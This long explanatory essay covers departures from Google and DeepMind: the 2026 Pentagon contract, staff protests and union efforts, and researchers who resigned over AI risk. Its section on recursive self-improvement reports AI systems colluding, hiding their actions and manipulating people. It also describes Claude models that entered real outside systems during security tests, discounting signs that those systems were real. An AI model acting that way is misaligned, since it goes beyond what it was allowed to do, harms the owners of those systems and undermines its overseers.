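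On February 4, 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google still promised in the new text to respect international law and human rights.

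Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". He meant that Google still weighed benefits against harms, as it always had, and required the benefits to be much larger. The 2018 text included that test, but it also had flat bans that applied however large the benefits were, and Google dropped those bans in the revision. Two months later, the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London wanted to join a union, and that at least five people had quit over Israel and the new principles.

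### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use", also called "all lawful use". These contracts let the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits set by the company. Legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that American authorities may legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system combine it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

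Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon gave the company days to drop those limits. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed deals with the Pentagon. After a backlash from staff and customers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called his company's deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said it would renegotiate parts of it.

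Google's staff knew that their company was also negotiating, and more than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed an open letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. Classified networks have no connection to the outside, so Google could not see how the military used its models. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summarized the argument that the only safeguard would be "trust us".

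The letter came before the agreement, probably by only a few hours, although Nolan's August report puts it afterward. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared shortly after noon, New York time, on April 27, and quotes the letter as referring to "ongoing negotiations". Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the two sides signed at 4 p.m. that day. People kept signing the letter afterward, and by early May it had about 1,000 names.

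Neither side has published the contract. Most public details come from a report by The Information, which Reuters could not verify, according to The Jerusalem Post. Under the reported terms, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

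Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but that Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so unpublished clauses might undo that guarantee.

Google responded that it was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, in a statement printed in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It said it still agreed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's treatment had also shown that a company could face consequences for refusing.

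Staff had forced Google out of Maven but could not stop this deal. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned in 2018, said that layoffs had weakened employees across the industry and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists its staff used to organize. A refusal by Google would also have mattered more to the Pentagon in 2018. By May 2026, the Pentagon had similar agreements with OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

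### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist on DeepMind's AI safety team, worked for months to prevent the company's Pentagon deal and resigned when he failed. He gives his account in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Outsiders can check his public actions and some of the documents, but they have only his account of the private conversations, and he says little about what the other people told him.

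Turner first raised a different contract with Google's leaders. In January 2026 officers of the Department of Homeland Security shot two people dead, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the department. He thought Google would ignore another petition and could survive the loss of a hundred ordinary engineers, but might listen to a few people it could not replace. Dean, then Google's chief scientist, had publicly condemned one of the killings, and Turner wrote to him in February. At Dean's suggestion, Turner then emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. He says none of them replied.

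When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic later that month, Turner drafted a petition asking Dean to do all he could to stop any deal that allowed autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. About 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. In March, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, at Turner's request. *The New York Times* reported that the Google signatures made some Pentagon officials warier of Google, because they remembered Maven and feared the company might back out again.

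Turner had lunch with Dean in California on March 17. He wanted Dean to tell Pichai that he would leave if Google signed a deal without limits, and he had written a 25-page counterproposal for Dean to bring. It required human control over each use of force and banned using AI to build profiles of people not already under investigation, but it allowed missile defense and logistics. A panel of seven senior staff would review contracts, and Google's AI employees would learn from a yearly report if management had overruled the panel. Turner suggested that Dean lead it. In his newsletter, turntrout, Turner writes that Dean "didn't champion the proposal".

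On April 1 Turner sent the plan to Hassabis, who told Turner to have two senior policy staff assess it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the plan but said an answer would take months. Google signed the deal before he got an answer. He learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m., and left on June 9 without another job.

He knew of one other person who had resigned over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. TechRadar reported that Mayrhofer told colleagues Google's management had "lost its moral compass". Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" but stayed.

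### The case for staying

Hassabis has argued for influencing Google from within. He tried for years to give DeepMind a legal structure that would let it overrule Google on safety, but Google refused. He then decided he could do more by earning the company's trust and being "at the table" when safety questions came up. Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table for every one of these contracts and that the Pentagon agreement contains no binding limit. He asks when insiders would win such a limit if they could not win even one there.

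This is a good argument against relying on goodwill, but it doesn't show that insiders achieve nothing. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, officially because it lacked resources. Turner mentions the case and accepts that the review can sometimes stop a project, but says it could do so here because everyone knew what the drones were for. Under "all lawful use", Google will often not know what the military does with a model, so its reviewers have little to assess.

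People who still worked at Google also caused the hesitation at the Pentagon in March. Officials could not have learned from a brief by former employees whether the company might back out. Turner's resignation did not change the contract.

Turner infers from the contract that Dean never threatened to leave. This is less convincing, because Dean might have made the threat and not gotten his way. He did leave in August, but to start a company.

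Turner also says that Dean and Hassabis broke the 2018 pledge by staying. They could answer that Google sells a general-purpose model and that its contract advises against autonomous weapons. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini were still too large and slow to run on a drone. But Google has given up the power to prevent its models from being used in such weapons, and someone who promised not to support them owes the public an explanation. Turner asked the signatories either to give one or to say that they no longer held to the pledge.

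### Sofia Liguori and the London union

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI for routing power through the electricity grid. She began to doubt the company when she learned about Nimbus. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

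Other researchers had resigned that September out of fear that AI might turn on humanity, but Liguori objected to what Google was already selling to the American and Israeli militaries. She said she could not work for a company that was going to help kill people. In her farewell letter she also gave up on the work that had drawn her there. AI might help to clean up power grids in "a fantasy world", she wrote, but companies were racing to build a different kind of AI. Turner, too, feared autonomous weapons, but he also warned that on a classified network there might be nobody with the right training watching the AI for signs of deception.

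Liguori also published DeepMind's employment contract, which forbids researchers to disparage the company for the rest of their lives. This clause may explain why some of the farewells of 2026 were warm. Google said it would ease the clause for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Steinhorn reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), an article sympathetic to the staff, that the company was also considering changes to existing contracts. Liguori had won a concession by leaving, but it concerned what staff may say, not the military work.

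Before she resigned, she had helped try to unionize DeepMind's London office. In May, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted by 98% to seek recognition. Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) points out that only union members voted, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion across the whole office. The members wanted Google to end its work for the American and Israeli militaries, restore the 2018 bans, create an independent ethics body, and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that a union could win staff a seat in the company's ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board. Such a seat would be more secure than Hassabis's because it would not depend on Google's trust.

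Google declined to recognize the union but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, according to *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), by the Communication Workers Union (CWU). On November 12 the CWU and a second union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. A CWU officer said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides, according to a *WIRED* report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

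Organizers expect a vote in the coming months among 1,000 to 1,200 employees, and Google would have to respect the result. Google argues that the law would require it to bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday, and British rules on compulsory recognition do cover only pay, hours and holidays. Even if staff won the vote, they would still have to persuade or pressure Google to discuss the Pentagon contract. Liguori told Steinhorn that the big AI companies "cannot afford strikes", though she did not think a strike was close.

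## The danger of AI as a reason to leave

Turner and Liguori objected to what particular customers might do with Google's models, but other researchers have left because they feared the technology itself, whoever used it. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the training methods behind modern neural networks. He joined Google in 2013, when it bought a small company he had started with two of his students in Toronto, and worked there part-time for ten years.

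### Geoffrey Hinton

On May 1, 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Hinton had resigned. He told the paper he worried that fake text, pictures and video would soon leave people unable to tell what was true, and that AI would take many jobs. He also feared that machines might one day escape human control. This fear was fairly new. In a 2021 speech, he had called autonomous weapons "much more terrifying than the prospect of robots taking over", according to MyJoyOnline. He used to think that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but by 2023 he no longer thought so.

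In interviews that week he explained what had changed his mind. He had long assumed that computer models would improve by becoming more like the brain. But GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, held far more knowledge than any one person, though he estimated that it had at most a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion. He thought its way of learning might be better than ours. He was also struck by how easily digital systems share knowledge. Thousands of copies of a model can each be trained on different data and then pool what they have learned by exchanging the values of their connections, while people have to explain things to one another in words.

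The point about sharing is true of digital systems. The comparison with the brain is weaker. GPT-4 had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its knowledge does not show that it learned more from each page than a person would.

Hinton thought the *Times* had implied that he left to criticize Google, and he corrected this on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that Google "has acted very responsibly". Jeff Dean said in a statement that the company remained committed to "a responsible approach to A.I."

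In June 2025 Hinton gave a different explanation on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. He said he had left because he was 75, wanted to retire and was making more mistakes when he programmed. He said his wish to speak freely affected only the exact date, because he was about to appear at a conference at MIT. He also said Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, but that people who work for a big company censor themselves.

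These accounts are more similar than they look, since Hinton had already told the BBC in May 2023 that his age was one reason he left. In both, he wanted to talk about the risks without weighing Google's interests, and he didn't leave over a quarrel with the company. But they differ in how strongly his resignation shows alarm about AI. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, suggested that big technology companies were promoting the fear of extinction for their own benefit. Hinton offered himself as a counterexample: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." If he was about to retire anyway, he gave up little to speak freely, and his resignation is weaker evidence of alarm than it seemed at the time.

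His later statements are better evidence. He signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes him as giving a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that the risk was "more than 50%". He explained that the higher number was his own view, and that he usually gave a lower one to allow for colleagues who worried less. Both numbers are judgments, and he has never claimed to have calculated them. According to Forbes Australia, he told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, was closer than expected and that we do not know how to control it.

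In 2025, less than two years after praising Google's conduct, he also used his freedom to criticize the company for dropping its ban on AI for weapons.

Alex Turner wanted Hinton to speak up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he was at a conference in Paris where Hinton was speaking by video, so he had to reach him through other people. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, agreed to try to bring Hinton and the eminent researcher Yoshua Bengio into a public statement. Bengio's office declined, and Russell's organization never issued a statement. Turner complains that respected people stayed quiet when it mattered, but this applies better to Russell, who had promised in front of an audience to act, than to Hinton, who may never have received the request.

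### Google researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Concern about AI's dangers had influenced some moves long before Hinton's. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who came to Google with him, left Google Brain at the end of 2015 to co-found OpenAI. It began as a nonprofit, and its founders said they wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, feared that Google, which already owned DeepMind, would control AGI alone. It is less clear that Sutskever shared this fear when he left. He later made safety his main public theme, and in 2024 he left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence.

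While at Google Brain, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with four others. The paper treats accidents as an engineering problem. In one example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess learns to switch off its own vision. Amodei moved to OpenAI in 2016, and Olah followed in 2018.

They helped found Anthropic in 2021, after leaving OpenAI with several colleagues. Amodei has since said, speaking of OpenAI, that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and that people who disagree should build their own. The founders' quarrel was with OpenAI's leaders, although Anthropic's founding is sometimes described as a revolt against Google.

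Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021. He worked on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. At DeepMind he had helped develop a method in which people compare pairs of a system's actions and the system learns to do more of what they prefer. In farewell posts to OpenAI in May 2024, quoted by the Milwaukee Independent, he wrote that he had joined because he thought it would be the best place to do his research. The posts were much harsher than anything he had published about DeepMind. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "until we finally reached a breaking point". He then went to Anthropic.

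Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, then at OpenAI, then at DeepMind. He is known for proposing that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that the judge can spot flaws in arguments they could not have produced. In 2024 he left DeepMind for the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests AI companies' models. He does not seem to have published his reasons. He may have left because an employee of a lab cannot judge its models independently, but that is a guess based on the job he took.

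Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool AI systems or extract their secrets, explained why he left in a March 2025 post, *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025). He called Google Brain in 2018 "by far, the best place" for open research, but wrote that a lot had changed since then, most importantly Brain's merger into DeepMind. He was joining Anthropic for a year to continue the same work. His complaint was about the conditions for research, much like the complaints of people who left to found companies.

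### The resignations of 2026

On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the labs were "gambling with our lives", as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Within a week, two researchers who had left DeepMind that summer made similar statements.

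Josh Engels worked on DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, where he tested how well a model's alignment held up under stress, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. He left in late August. He wrote on X that he had enjoyed working at DeepMind but found the chance of AI doing great harm within five years frighteningly high, as reported in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026). He did not give a probability. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) gives the English phrase as "immense harm", which could include harms well short of extinction.

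Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. He plans to study why models become misaligned and whether existing safeguards are good enough. Many of his former colleagues had moved to Anthropic or OpenAI, partly for shares that might make them rich, so his refusal made it hard to argue that his warning was a career move.

Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer, left in July and went public on September 14. He said AI had "the potential to kill us all", according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Former Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026). His main concern was that AI may be advancing faster than alignment research, so people may not learn how to control these systems before they need to, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*.

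Robert O'Callahan, a programmer in New Zealand who had earlier worked on the Firefox browser, resigned on September 25. His team at DeepMind was developing chips. Of the three, only his thinking can be followed over a longer period, because he had been writing about it on his blog.

In November 2025, after a three-week trip to DeepMind's offices, O'Callahan (2025) wrote in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* that AI would "most likely be disastrous for humanity" and that he considered resigning "almost every day". Most of the colleagues he asked believed AGI was coming quickly and doubted that it would do more good than harm, but they felt that someone else would build it if they did not. Nobody he met was strongly confident that things would turn out well. Some said they would quit if Google offered erotic chat in Gemini, and he found it interesting that this was a clearer line for them than extinction.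 The conversations were informal and only with people willing to talk, and he had heard that some of the strongest critics had already left.

He stayed then because his work was "quite far removed" from making AI more capable and would probably add computing capacity only over a long period. Ten months later he left because of the same work. In his farewell email, as translated in 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), he wrote that his team aimed to make AI much cheaper and faster to run, that AI was already moving too fast, and that a follower of Jesus could not ignore the effects of his own work.

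O'Callahan argues that a real risk of catastrophe is alarming even if catastrophe is not certain, and that it probably makes pursuing superintelligence in the near future irresponsible. He objected to taking part, so the argument that someone else would do the work did not persuade him. His leaving probably did not delay the chips much, and he did not say it would. He had also tried political means. In July he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In October he wrote about what New Zealand could do.

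Google declined to comment on his departure. But Demis Hassabis, its most senior AI scientist, supported Dario Amodei's call that September for a slower pace of development, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Hassabis and the people who left seem to agree that development is too fast, but they disagree about whether someone who thinks so should keep working on it.

### The argument from recursive self-improvement

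Engels and Coxon both based their warnings on recursive self-improvement. If each new model is better at AI research than the one before, progress speeds up. Companies are openly pursuing recursive self-improvement. OpenAI hired Lilian Weng to lead its work on it, and Richard Socher's startup, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for it, according to Axios.

There is no obvious reason for this process to stop once AI matches human researchers. People have to check each new model before using it to build another, and they have less time to do so as the pace increases. If nobody catches a flaw in one model, its successors may inherit it. Eventually a system could be more capable than its supervisors and pursue goals they did not intend. Coxon wrote that such systems would "acquire real power and resources". Engels concluded that researchers do not know how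 to make the process safe and need more time.

The speed of the loop is uncertain. Research needs experiments, which take chips and time, so even a cleverer researcher has to wait for results. The automated loops at Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop do not show whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If ideas get harder to find as fast as the models get better at finding them, progress could stay steady.

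Alignment also may not fall behind, because AI could speed up safety research too. But the results of that research would be hard to check. Researchers can test a faster chip or a better coding model today, but they can't fully test a method for controlling a superintelligence until one exists. This seems to me the strongest part of the case for more time, and it holds even if the loop turns out to be fairly slow.

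Engels cited recent incidents in which AI systems had colluded, broken into companies, hidden what they were doing and manipulated people. The break-ins are well documented. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. This is evidence of recklessness by the models and poor precautions by the testers. It does not show that a model had a long-term plan of its own, but a developer still would not want a reckless system to design its successor.

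### Andrew Ng and François Chollet

Some prominent people who left Google think these fears are misplaced. Andrew Ng left Google Brain in 2012 to co-found Coursera, which offers university courses online. An online class he taught at Stanford had drawn about 100,000 students, and he wanted to do more online teaching. In 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought both problems were too far away for anyone to do useful work on them.

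That was a reasonable view of the AI of 2015. But the comparison depends on Mars being empty, and AI systems have since broken into real companies. Ng still thinks that people overestimate how close AGI is. In January 2026 he used his newsletter, *The Batch*, to propose a stricter test, in which an AI would have to do a skilled person's job on a computer for several days, with a judge choosing the tasks. His other claim, that companies promote the fear to get rules that hurt their competitors, may explain some lobbying, but not the actions of Engels or Coxon, who gave up money. O'Callahan wrote that he had seen no solid evidence for the claim.

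François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used tool for building neural networks, left Google in November 2024 after more than nine years. He founded Ndea with Mike Knoop, who co-founded the software company Zapier. Like David Silver, he wanted to build a different kind of AI. He thought language models mostly stored and recombined patterns from their training data, so making them larger would give them more skills without making them better at handling unfamiliar problems. Ndea combines neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples.

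Chollet had also attacked the argument from recursive self-improvement. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he pointed out that science already improves its own tools, yet its progress has been roughly steady even as the number of scientists and their budgets have grown enormously, because each discovery makes the next one harder. This is a serious objection to the idea of a sudden takeoff. But all of that progress depended on human researchers, who take decades to train and cannot be copied, and the people who fear self-improvement expect AI to remove this limit.

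Chollet's views on language models are easier to check because in 2019 he introduced a test, ARC-AGI, which consists of puzzles with colored grids. The solver sees a few examples, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy, but OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5%. A month after Chollet left Google, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. He called it a genuine breakthrough but said it was not AGI, and his foundation, ARC Prize, made harder versions of the test.

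| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (more complex grid puzzles) | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games without instructions) | under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The November scores come from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are from the standard setup. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, which ARC Prize verified.

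Chollet can fairly say that larger models alone did not solve his puzzles. He had said that something beyond scaling would be needed, and o3 and its successors also learned, through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. But in June 2024 he also said that OpenAI had probably set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, partly by drawing so much attention to language models. That looks wrong now, since the systems that solved his puzzles grew out of those models. In 2025 he said he had shortened his forecast for AGI from ten years to about five because models had begun to adapt to problems they had not seen before. He has always said that a high score on ARC does not amount to AGI. He thinks AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise a task that is easy for people and hard for AI.
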